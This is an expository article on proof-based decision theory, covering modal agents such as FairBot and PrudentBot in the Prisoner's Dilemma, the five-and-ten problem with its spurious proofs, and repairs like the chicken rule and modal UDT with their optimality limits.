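- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
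- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The check in PA makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. The check in PA+1 makes it defect against opponents like CooperateBot that cooperate even with a program that always defects.

PA is too weak for PrudentBot's check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA would prove this only if it were inconsistent, so FB(DB) = C is equivalent to □⊥. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot therefore requires PA+1, as does proving that PrudentBot does. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would find no proof that its copy defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against its copy.

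Using PA+1 for both checks would not help either. The agent's cooperation with DefectBot would then be equivalent to □□⊥, and proving that the agent defects against DefectBot would take PA+2. The check on how the opponent plays against DefectBot has to use a stronger system than the check on whether the opponent cooperates with the agent.

PA+1 proves a sentence S exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → S. PrudentBot's rule is therefore

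PB(X) = C ↔ □[X(PB) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DB) = D]).

This is enough to work out its matches:

- **Against DefectBot**, the part before ∧ becomes □⊥, because DefectBot never cooperates. The other part always holds, because DefectBot defects against itself. The solution is □⊥.
- **Against FairBot**, the sentence FB(DB) = D is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The check on DefectBot becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which always holds. What remains is that each agent cooperates if and only if PA proves that the other does, which is the Löbian circle again. The solution is ⊤.
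- **Against itself**, the check on DefectBot always holds, because PB(DB) = D is also equivalent to ¬□⊥. What remains is p ↔ □p, and the solution is again ⊤.
- **Against CooperateBot**, the opponent's cooperation is trivially provable. The check on DefectBot becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which simplifies to □□⊥.

The table shows PrudentBot's action at each world in these four matches.

| World | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against itself | Against CooperateBot |
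|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | C |
| 2 | D | C | C | D |
| 3 | D | C | C | D |

The last row gives the actual actions, since no column changes after world 2. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and itself, and defects against DefectBot and CooperateBot. It defects against CooperateBot only from world 2 onward, so PA+2 can prove that it defects but PA+1 cannot.

PrudentBot still misses some chances to cooperate. For example, it defects against a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. This FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □□⊥ holds, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot, as PrudentBot requires. If PrudentBot used PA+2 for that check, the two would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that a designer can use an arbitrarily strong system for the DefectBot check, so that PrudentBot cooperates with more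 programs, without making it less safe, because its safety depends only on the check in PA.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot both act on what is provable about their opponent's actions. Barasz and colleagues generalise this to a class they call modal agents. An agent X is modal if there are a formula φ and simpler modal agents Y₁, ..., Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z,

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, ..., Z(Yₙ) = C).

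The formula must be modalized in all of its variables, which means X can use facts about its opponent only inside a □. An agent that refers to no other agents has rank 0. An agent of rank k refers only to agents of lower rank, which prevents circular definitions. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot.

Every match between two modal agents has exactly one outcome, which an algorithm can compute, even though predicting an arbitrary program can be impossible. To compute how X plays against Y, we first compute how each plays against the simpler agents that the other's formula mentions. These matches involve lower ranks, so the process ends. Substituting Y's formula into X's then gives an equation for the single sentence X(Y) = C. Since this sentence occurs only inside boxes, the fixed-point theorem gives exactly one solution,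 and a finite table of worlds determines whether the sentence is true. Letting an agent's formula mention its own action also makes no difference, because the theorem lets us eliminate that reference and get an equivalent modal agent.

Modal agents respond to their opponents' behaviour, not their syntax. If PA proves that Y and Z take the same action against every opponent, then a modal agent X treats them alike, because they produce equivalent inputs to X's formula and replacing a sentence inside a □ with a provably equivalent one makes no difference. CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent, since it cooperates with its exact copy but not with a rewritten version that behaves the same way.

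PrudentBot refers to DefectBot because no modal agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Let X be an agent of rank 0 with formula φ. Against CooperateBot, the input to φ is always true, so X(CB) = C is equivalent to φ(⊤). Against FairBot, the input is "FairBot cooperates with X", which is equivalent to □[X(FB) = C]. If FairBot cooperates with X, PA has proved X(FB) = C, so by D1 it also proves □[X(FB) = C]. The input is then provably equivalent to ⊤, so X must take the same action against FairBot as against CooperateBot.

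The result depends on the cooperation being mutual. For example, an agent that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent cooperates has rank 0 and defects against CooperateBot. Against FairBot, its equation is p ↔ ¬□□p, whose solution ¬□□⊥ is true but not provable in PA. The agent therefore cooperates, but FairBot finds no proof of this and defects.

### Why there is no best modal agent

No program does as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X, there is an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. Modal agents cannot single out an opponent by its code, so this argument does not rule out a best agent among them. According to Arbital, such an agent should avoid exploitation, cooperate wherever mutual cooperation is possible, and exploit its opponent wherever possible. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to such an agent,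 each with an example.

TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates only with exploitable agents. CooperateBot gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. More generally, if two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

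PrudentBot does worse than FairBot against some opponents, although Arbital states that it dominates FairBot. One such opponent cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot and this opponent cooperate with each other and get 2 each. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so this opponent defects against PrudentBot, which gets only 0.

JustBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else can exploit JustBot and get 3. No modal agent can do this, because FairBot follows the same rule as JustBot, so the two always behave alike and a modal agent cannot tell them apart. Even the best modal agent, if there were one, would therefore do worse against JustBot than a program that simply compares code.

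WaitFairBot tests how far ahead an agent can predict. There is one version for each number K:

WFB(X) = C ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WFB) = C]).

WaitFairBot cooperates with an agent X if PA+K proves that X cooperates with it, but its formula also makes it defect at worlds 0 to K. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. They omit the proof because of its length, but the main idea can be seen from the chain of worlds. Suppose X defects against DefectBot at every world from K onward. Because X is a modal agent, its action at world K depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot defects just as DefectBot does. X therefore also defects against WaitFairBot at world K. From world K + 1 onward, WaitFairBot cooperates only if X cooperated at world K and at every later world so far, so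 WaitFairBot never cooperates with X.

K = 1 is already large enough for FairBot and PrudentBot. A FairBot that searches in PA+n cooperates with every WaitFairBot whose K is smaller than n, but no fixed n is larger than every K.

Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may still be good enough against the agents it is likely to meet, whether they ignore predictions, as CooperateBot and DefectBot do, or depend on them sensibly, as FairBot does. They don't expect agents like TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, but they have no formal definition of "naturally". WaitFairBot is harder to dismiss, because it punishes no one and is only slow to show that it cooperates. According to a closing comment on Arbital's page, the evidence is now against any deeply useful form of optimality for modal agents.

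### Should an agent defect against CooperateBot?

PrudentBot improves on FairBot only if an agent ought to exploit CooperateBot. One could instead see it as a virtue that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues reply that this view treats CooperateBot too much like a person. They imagine someone with a cold who must decide whether to go out in public. He would ordinarily stay at home and infect nobody. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate, put him in hospital and perhaps cause an outbreak there. It almost certainly won't, so it plays the part of CooperateBot in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating in return would mean going out and spreading the virus, but nobody would infect his friends to repay it for staying mild.

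This deliberately silly example shows that, if we allow sufficiently broad hypotheticals, we can describe almost anything as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues add that it might make sense to negotiate with the virus if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. And if someone cared about viruses as much as about his friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. They note that both qualifications apply far more to human beings than to viruses.

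With these payoffs, there is a strong case for defecting against CooperateBot. It cooperates whatever happens, so an agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and the payoffs already include any concern for the other player. The better objection to defecting is that a test for unconditional cooperators can exclude useful partners. For example, PrudentBot loses the cooperation of a FairBot that uses PA+1.

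A comment on *Yet More Modal Combat* raises a similar problem with a bot that cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation isn't too obvious. Cooperation is too obvious if a formal system W can prove it. For a FairBot to cooperate with this bot, its own system must prove that W doesn't prove the FairBot's cooperation, and hence that W is consistent. A FairBot that uses W itself can't do this, so the bot loses a partner that would never have exploited it. The commenter suggests that such a bot goes too far in defecting against obvious cooperators.

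### Games with more than one acceptable outcome

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for two agents to try to prove. Other games may have several acceptable outcomes, and proof search doesn't determine which one to choose. Suppose two programs must each go to the park or the station, and each gets 1 if they go to the same place and 0 otherwise. Program P goes to the park if PA proves that its opponent does, and goes to the station otherwise. Program S goes to the station if PA proves that its opponent does, and goes to the park otherwise.

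Löb's theorem implies that two copies of P meet at the park and two copies of S meet at the station. The table below is for P against S.

| World | P | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | park | station |
| 1 | station | park |
| 2 | station | park |

Neither program finds the proof it searches for, so each goes to its default place and they miss each other. Each program works well with its own copies, but their designers chose different actions to depend on a proof. Barasz and colleagues list this problem as open. They observe that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, without resolving the conflict. If the players also prefer different outcomes, their designers have a reason to choose different rules.

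*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition of modal agents to any finite game by giving an agent one formula for each action, where exactly one of these formulas holds. It then studies several games in which players choose modal agents. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The ordinary game has an equilibrium in which each player shows heads or tails with equal probability, but the version with modal agents has none, even if players may choose their agents at random.

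This happens because modal agents are deterministic, and each one's action eventually stops changing along the chain of worlds. An opponent can play, at each world, the move that would have beaten the agent's move at the previous world, so it wins once the agent's action stops changing. A single modal agent can do this against any finite list of agents. Since there are only countably many modal agents, any random choice among them falls within some finite list with probability close to 1. Each player can therefore win almost every time against any fixed strategy of the other, so no equilibrium exists. An equilibrium exists again if the agents themselves can randomise their actions.

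The same post considers a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator has such a high payoff that both players prefer an even chance of exploiting or being exploited to certain mutual cooperation. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium, but both players could do better by choosing at random who exploits whom. They can do this without communicating, because if one player picks a program at random, the other's program can read which one it is. The choice then works like a coin toss that both can see. Such an equilibrium exists, but it requires agents of unlimited rank.

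Coalitions remain a problem even when every program is transparent. Suppose three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins, and a division takes effect if two of them propose it. Whatever the three agree on, two of them can do better by dividing the third's share between themselves. This is still true if the pirates are modal agents, even ones that can randomise. Barasz and colleagues list bargaining among three or more agents as an open problem. A commenter on the post about other games calls modal combat, the study of matches between modal agents, "increasingly deprecated", partly because of results like these. The commenter prefers to study decision theory with logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

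## How an agent can prove its way to the worse option

FairBot and PrudentBot follow rules that their designers wrote for one game. A more general agent would work out which action is best in any world program that contains it. It could do this by proving what each action leads to and taking the action with the best result. This rule handles some difficult problems well, but it can make an agent choose five dollars over ten.

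### Proving what each action leads to

Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that FairBots cooperate, proposed the rule in 2010 in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent A, which knows its own source code and that of the world program U, searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form

A() = a → U() = u.

When the search ends, the agent takes the action a with the highest u it has found. Slepnev meant this as a formal version of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), which judges an action by what follows if the agent's algorithm outputs it everywhere the algorithm runs.

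Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone, or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The world program calls A twice, once as the prediction that decides whether the closed box is filled, and once to determine which boxes the agent takes. Short proofs show that taking one box leads to 1,000,000 and taking both leads to 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

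The agent isn't told that its output matters in two places. It works this out from the code of U, which doesn't take an action as input. *Controlling Constant Programs* points out that the code of such a program completely determines its output. The agent controls U only in the sense that U's output depends logically on the agent's.

A reader of Slepnev's later post *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) asked why the world program shouldn't take the agent's action as an input. One reply was that there are many ways to rewrite the program to do this, and some of them are wrong. Suppose U contains the agent and a slightly altered copy that always gives the same output as the agent. If the rewrite replaces only the original with an input, the agent will treat the copy's action as fixed and defect against it in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

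Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, has a similar difficulty. It represents the world as a graph of causes and effects, changes the agent's action, and works out the effects. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, object that it is unclear how to draw such a graph if the agent is a collection of transistors or is spread over several machines. The theory also recommends defecting against an identical copy, because neither player's action causes the other's. Many decision theorists accept this, but Soares and Fallenstein do not. A proof-based agent avoids both difficulties, since a proof of what follows from A() = C covers every copy of A in the world program. In their example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. The agent proves that cooperating leads to 2 and defecting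 leads to 1, so it cooperates.

### Why the rule looks sound

A deterministic agent takes only one action, so A() = a is false for every other action a. A false sentence implies anything, so the agent might seem likely to prove that some action it won't take leads to a fortune.

Slepnev answers that acting on such a proof would make its "if" part true. If the highest result the agent has found is 1,000,000 for action a, it takes a and, if PA is sound, gets 1,000,000. The agent therefore always gets the result it expects from the action it chooses.

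For the same reason, an agent whose proof search is long enough can't prove too early that it will reject an action a. If it did, it could quickly prove that a leads to any result, including the highest one on its list. It would then take a, and PA would have proved something false.

This argument shows that the agent won't overrate the action it takes, but the agent might still underrate the others. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post noticed this gap. If the agent proves that action 1 leads to 5 and action 2 leads to 1,000, the argument shows that it will take action 2 and get 1,000, but not that it would have got 5 by taking action 1.

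The commenter did not expect this to cause trouble for proof search, but described an agent for which it would. Suppose the world returns 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent relies on a module that assigns 99% probability to each of the sentences "action 1 leads to 1" and "action 2 leads to 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences are then true, the first because the agent did not take action 1, so checking whether the module assigns high probabilities to false sentences would not reveal the fault.

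### The five-and-ten problem

Proof search turned out to have the same weakness. Benja Fallenstein was the first to point this out, according to cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*; cousin_it is Slepnev's username. The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe it with two programs:

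- **The universe, U,** returns 10 if A() = 10, and returns 5 if A() = 5.
- **The agent, A,** spends a long time trying to prove comparisons of the two actions. Each comparison is written [A() = 5 → U() = x] ∧ [A() = 10 → U() = y], where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent proves one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

The agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, although we would expect it to find none.

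Let P be the sentence "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0", or

[A() = 5 → U() = 5] ∧ [A() = 10 → U() = 0].

PA proves each of the following lines:

1. □P → A() = 5, from the agent's code. If there is a proof of P, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. A() = 5 → U() = 5, from the universe's code.
3. A() = 5 → ¬(A() = 10), since the agent has only one output.
4. ¬(A() = 10) → [A() = 10 → U() = 0], since a false sentence implies anything.
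5. A() = 5 → P, from lines 2, 3 and 4.
6. □P → P, from lines 1 and 5.
7. P, from line 6 by Löb's theorem.

The agent eventually finds a proof of P and takes the five. Line 1 assumes the search is unlimited. If it is limited, the argument needs the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is a valid proof that an action has a bad result, but the conclusion holds only because the agent does not take the action. PA also proves A() = 10 → U() = 10, directly from the code of U. This doesn't contradict P, because the two sentences together imply that the agent does not take the ten, which is true.

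### The same equation as FairBot's

We can simplify P by replacing U() with the value that the universe returns in each case.

| A() | U() | A() = 5 → U() = 5 | A() = 10 → U() = 0 | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | true | true | true |
| 10 | 10 | true | false | false |

P is true exactly when the agent takes the five. PA can check this table, so if p is the sentence "the agent takes the five", PA proves P ↔ p. It follows that □P is equivalent to □p. An agent that takes the five if and only if PA proves P therefore satisfies

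p ↔ □p.

This is the equation for a FairBot playing against itself, and its only solution is that p is true. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the FairBot's hypothesis that its copy cooperates is self-fulfilling. The hypothesis that the five is better is self-fulfilling in the same way.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument may work only for an agent hard-coded to look for one arbitrary sentence, which is hardly trying to get the most money. But Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the five if it can prove any of three sentences, those with (x, y) = (5, 0), (10, 0) or (10, 5). When x = 10, the first half of the sentence is true only if the agent does not take the five. When y is 0 or 5, the second half is true only if the agent does not take the ten. The agent must take one of them, so both sentences with x = 10 are equivalent to ⊥. The agent's full rule is therefore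 p ↔ (□p ∨ □⊥). If PA proved a contradiction, it would also prove p, so □⊥ adds nothing and the rule is again p ↔ □p.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* sums up the rule as "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", and adds that proving you will do something is not a good reason to do it. FairBot has a better reason to act on its proof, because cooperating is risky only if the opponent might defect, and the proof rules this out. The five-and-ten problem has no opponent, and the agent's proof is only about its own choice.

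The result also depends on which action needs a proof. An agent could instead take the five unless it can prove that the ten is better. The sentence "taking 5 yields 5, and taking 10 yields 10" follows directly from the code of U, so this agent would prove it and take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant's agent may find the same proof, but it is programmed to ignore any comparison that favours the ten.

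### Why true statements can mislead

The agent makes this bad choice even though its proof system is sound. Every sentence the agent proves is true, including "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0". When the agent takes the five, the "if" part is false, so the sentence is true whatever number follows. The agent needs to know what it would get if it took the ten, which is 10. It can't learn this from sentences of the form A() = 10 → U() = u, because all of them are true.

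The agent also can't correct this mistake by thinking longer, because its action makes P true and nothing it proves later will contradict P. It can't learn from experience either, since it never takes the ten. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same problem for logical inductors, which set their probabilities through a market of betting algorithms. An algorithm can bet that an action would turn out badly. If the agent therefore avoids the action, the algorithm loses no money and can make the same bet again.

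Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* traces the problem to comparing actions. An agent that only wants a result of at least 7 can take any action for which it proves "if I take this action, the result is at least 7." When it takes the action, the "if" part is true, so it gets what it wanted. An agent that wants the best result must also evaluate the actions it rejects, and for those the "if" part is false.

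Fallenstein shows that an agent can have this problem even if it doesn't need to prove that an action is the best one possible, which realistic agents can rarely do. Suppose an agent has a fallback action and abandons it only if it can prove that some other action is better. It must then evaluate the fallback that it is about to abandon. Demski and Garrabrant's agent does this, with taking the ten as its fallback.

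Vacuous implications can also make an action look too good. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that can choose High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and always chooses Low. A separate procedure has to name the program's best action by looking for one that provably leads to a payoff of 3. PA proves that the program does not choose Med, so it also proves the vacuous implication that choosing Med leads to 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it names Med.

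To compare its actions properly, an agent needs a way to reason about counterlogicals, which are suppositions that are logically impossible. We can answer an ordinary counterfactual question, such as "What would happen if there were an apple in mid-air here?", by imagining a slightly different state of the world and applying the laws of physics to it. But A's code determines its output, so if A() does not return 10, asking "What would happen if A() returned 10?" means supposing something logically impossible. We could instead imagine a world in which only the agent's physical output is different, but its copies' outputs would stay the same, so the agent would again defect against an identical opponent.

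Some counterlogicals seem to have clear answers. Soares and Fallenstein consider what would happen to the cryptography that protects the internet if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems right to say that the cryptography would fail, and this would still seem right if someone proved that P ≠ NP. But given such a proof, "the cryptography would be fine" would follow from P = NP just as well in formal logic. Soares and Fallenstein know of no formal method suitable for decision theory that evaluates counterlogicals, and they are not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

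Barasz and colleagues present provability as a framework for counterfactual reasoning, but their agents do not have to evaluate counterlogicals. FairBot only checks what its opponent actually does. PrudentBot also checks how its opponent treats DefectBot, but that is a separate match with a definite result. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent has to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

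### Which proof comes first

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the ten the default, so that only a proof in favour of the five could affect the agent's choice. A fairer agent would look for any proof that compares the two actions and take whichever action the proof ranks higher. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it checks short proofs first, it takes the ten in the five-and-ten problem, because the straightforward proof, which works out what U returns in each case, is very short.

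When the world is hard to predict, a spurious proof may be much shorter than an honest one. cousin_it describes a world that returns 5 for action 1 and otherwise carries out a long, complicated computation before returning 10. An honest proof that the other action is better has to work through the computation, so it gets longer as the computation gets more complicated. A spurious proof in favour of action 1 can ignore the computation, because the agent never takes the action that would start it, so the proof stays about the same length. An agent that checks short proofs first could easily find the spurious proof first.

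A longer search helps some agents and hurts others. Slepnev's original rule uses the highest result found for each action, so a proof that an action leads to 10 outweighs a proof that it leads to 0. An agent using this rule is safe if its search is long enough to find the proof that taking the ten leads to 10. Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the ten only if it stops searching before it finds the spurious proof.

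It is less clear that an agent acting on the first comparison it finds will go wrong. cousin_it's worked example uses a different agent, which receives a proof from a separate program, Q. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action, and otherwise it makes its own decision. The world returns 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. Q searches only for a proof of the sentence X, "action 1 leads to 5, and any other action leads to at most 5". If X has a proof, Q finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes X true. By Löb's theorem, X therefore has a proof, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

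Vladimir Nesov, whose ideas Slepnev's rule builds on, commented that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring non-spurious proofs, and that this is enough to make the spurious proof's conclusion true. The agent checks Q's proof, but this doesn't protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

Another commenter asked whether one could design a world in which an agent that searches for proofs in order of length would find a particular spurious proof first. cousin_it did not know. A reader tried several constructions, but cousin_it pointed out a gap in the argument for one of them. To apply Löb's theorem, PA must prove that if the spurious sentence has a proof, the agent acts on it. This isn't obvious for an agent that stops at the first comparison it finds, because the agent may find a different proof earlier and act on that one. Demski and Garrabrant nevertheless say that the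 shortest proof will be spurious in a world that is hard enough to predict. The difference in length makes this plausible, but they do not give a worked proof.

An agent can also make the right choice because of a spurious proof. In a version of the world that cousin_it considers, the long computation returns 0 instead of 10, so action 1 is the better choice. The agent may take it after finding the same kind of proof as before, without working out what the computation returns.

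## Repairs to proof-based choice and the limits of their guarantees

The agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong because PA proves that the agent will not take the ten, and any claim about the payoff for taking it then follows. One repair is to ensure that PA contains no such proof. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) does this by requiring the agent to take an action immediately if it can prove that it will not take that action.

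### The chicken rule

Slepnev gives his agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program eventually stops. A program that searches for a proof of φ stops exactly when PA proves φ, so the oracle can tell the agent whether a proof exists, however long it is. In a world program U, the agent A then decides as follows:

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take a.
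2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a number u for which PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such number, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest number.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Nesov had worked out earlier that year in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

If PA is sound, it does not prove of any action that the agent will not take it, so step 1 never applies. If PA did prove this of some action, step 1 would make the agent take an action that PA had proved it would not take, and PA would have proved something false.

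So no action has two different provable payoffs. If PA proved both A() = a → U() = u and A() = a → U() = v for different u and v, it would also prove A() ≠ a, because U has only one output. In the five-and-ten problem, short proofs from the code of U show that taking the five leads to 5 and taking the ten leads to 10. PA therefore proves no other payoff for either action, and the agent takes the ten.

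PA cannot prove that the agent takes the ten. If PA proved this, it would also prove that the agent does not take the five. Since the agent checks the five first in step 1, it would then have to take the five. The chain of worlds shows which system can prove that the agent takes the ten.

| World | □(does not take the five) | □(does not take the ten) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | five |
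| 1 | false | true | ten |
| 2 | false | false | ten |
| 3 | false | false | ten |

The agent takes the five only at world 0, which represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, so PA+1 proves that the agent takes the ten. Its only evidence about the five therefore comes from a world where the chicken rule forces that choice. This is harmless here because the payoff for the five is the same at every world, but it causes trouble when the payoff depends on whether PA is consistent.

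Slepnev's agent takes whichever action PA proves to be best, but gives up at step 2 if PA proves no payoff for some action. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* points out that step 3 also requires the agent to be able to compare any two payoffs, which is possible for fractions but not for real numbers in general.

### Modal UDT

Slepnev later found a version that needs no separate chicken rule. Modal UDT has a list of possible outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a list of actions in any fixed order. It decides as follows:

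1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Go through the actions in order. If PA proves that an action leads to the outcome in hand, take that action and stop.
3. If PA proves this of no action, move to the next outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If no outcomes remain, take the first action on the list.

The chicken rule is now implicit. If PA proves that the agent will not take a, it also proves, vacuously, that a leads to the best outcome. The agent then stops at the best outcome and takes either a or another action that provably leads there. If PA is sound, the agent can't take a, so it takes the other action and gets the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein, who credit this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, conclude that either modal UDT gets the best outcome or PA cannot prove that the agent will reject any particular action. Spurious proofs can therefore exist only when the agent gets the best outcome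 anyway.

Suppose modal UDT faces the five-and-ten problem and checks the five first. Taking the five leads to 5, so the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 10" is true only if the agent does not take the five. Let p be "the agent takes the five". The agent takes the five if and only if PA proves that it does not:

p ↔ □¬p.

This equation's solution is □⊥, which is false, so the agent takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant's agent satisfies p ↔ □p instead and takes the five.

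If modal UDT checks the ten first, it finds the genuine proof immediately. PA can then prove that the agent takes the ten, so it also proves the spurious sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 10", but the agent never acts on that sentence. A comment under Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014) gives this example, and another comment concludes that a repair only has to remove the malignant spurious proofs.

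Newcomb's problem works similarly. The predictor runs the agent's code, so its prediction always matches the agent's choice. The conceivable payoffs, from best to worst, are $1,001,000 for taking both boxes when the closed one is full, $1,000,000 for taking only the full closed box, $1,000 for taking both boxes when the closed one is empty, and $0 for taking only the empty closed box.

Modal UDT first looks for a proof in PA that an action leads to $1,001,000. Neither action does, so if PA proved that one did, it would also prove that the agent does not take that action. But the agent would take the action because of the first proof, so PA would have proved something false. This is impossible if PA is sound, so the agent finds no such proof and moves on to $1,000,000. PA proves from the code of U that taking only the closed box leads to $1,000,000, so the agent takes only that box.

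Modal UDT is defined with an oracle, but an ordinary computer can work out what it does. *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains how to translate each question to the oracle into a boxed sentence. The agent refers to the world's outcome only in these questions, so its definition is fully modalized and has exactly one solution, which a finite calculation can find.

Others have arrived at similar repairs. In *A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018), the agent finds every function f for which PA proves U() = f(A()). It scores each action by the highest value that any of these functions gives it, and takes the action with the highest score. The true function is among those it finds, so every action scores at least its true payoff. If a false function scored an action above its true payoff and the agent took that action, PA would have proved something false. Slepnev replied that this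 was close to his oracle agent. The chicken rule also turned out to be a predecessor of a 2023 proposal that agents should threaten to do the impossible.

### When modal UDT is optimal

In November 2014, Fallenstein proved a guarantee for modal UDT that goes beyond these examples. It applies to problems that are fair in the sense that GL proves any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Fallenstein calls such problems provably extensional. The payoff may depend on what the agent does, but not on how it reached its decision.

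For a problem to be fair, it isn't enough that equal actions happen to lead to equal outcomes. Suppose one agent always takes a single box in Newcomb's problem and another does so if and only if PA is consistent. Both take a single box, but PA proves this only of the first. A predictor that searches for proofs in PA would treat them differently, so a problem with that predictor is not fair. A problem is always fair if it mentions the agent's action only outside provability boxes, which means it can run the agent but can't depend on what PA can prove about it. The five-and-ten problem and the version of Newcomb's problem above both meet this condition.

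By Fallenstein's theorem, for every fair problem there is a number n such that modal UDT searching for proofs in PA+n gets the best outcome any agent can get on that problem.

Fallenstein's first proof added a single true axiom φ to PA, which lists the outcome that each action leads to. The proof has two parts:

- **The agent finds a good enough action.** If action a leads to the best attainable outcome, φ says so for an agent that always takes a. Because the problem is fair, PA with φ can prove the same thing for modal UDT.
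- **The agent doesn't stop too early.** If it found a proof that some action led to an even better outcome, it would take that action. PA with φ is sound, so the agent would then get an outcome that no agent can get.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the agent doesn't need the axiom φ, which lists the results of every action and so seems to give away the answer. A sufficiently strong consistency axiom is enough, as a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* explains. φ contains no propositional letters, so its truth value stops changing somewhere along the chain of worlds. Since φ is true, it holds at every world from some n upward, which is exactly the condition for PA+n to prove it.

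The chain also gives an upper bound on the n needed. A problem whose definition contains k boxes settles by world k, so PA+k is strong enough. For a problem without boxes, such as five-and-ten, PA is enough.

A problem with one box (provability operator) shows why PA isn't always enough. Suppose an agent gets a good outcome by taking action 1 if PA is consistent, or by taking action 2 if PA is inconsistent. The problem is fair because PA's consistency doesn't depend on the agent. Action 1 is the right choice, but PA can't prove its own consistency. Working through the chain of worlds shows that a modal UDT agent that searches in PA and checks action 1 first takes action 2 and gets the bad outcome. If it searches in PA+1 instead, it can prove that action 1 leads to the good outcome, and it takes action 1.

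*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* also compares modal UDT with other modal decision theories, which are rules that choose an action from facts about what is provable about the world. It proves that on a fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any such theory T if modal UDT's proof system can prove which action T takes and which outcome T gets.

### Evil problems

In Fallenstein's theorem, n may depend on the problem. No single n works for every fair problem, and no other modal decision theory does either. Fallenstein shows this by constructing an "evil" problem for each theory.

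Any modal decision theory T, such as modal UDT with PA+5, has an evil problem, which calculates what T would do in that same problem. It gives the second-best outcome to any agent that takes the same action as T, and the best outcome to any agent that takes a different one. The definition is self-referential, but T refers to the world only inside boxes, so by the fixed-point theorem T has exactly one action in the problem. The problem is also fair, because the agent's action is compared with T's action outside any box. T always gets the second-best outcome, while an agent that blindly takes another action gets the best one.

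Randomising doesn't help T. If there are N actions, the problem can reward the one T is least likely to take, so T gets the reward with probability at most 1/N.

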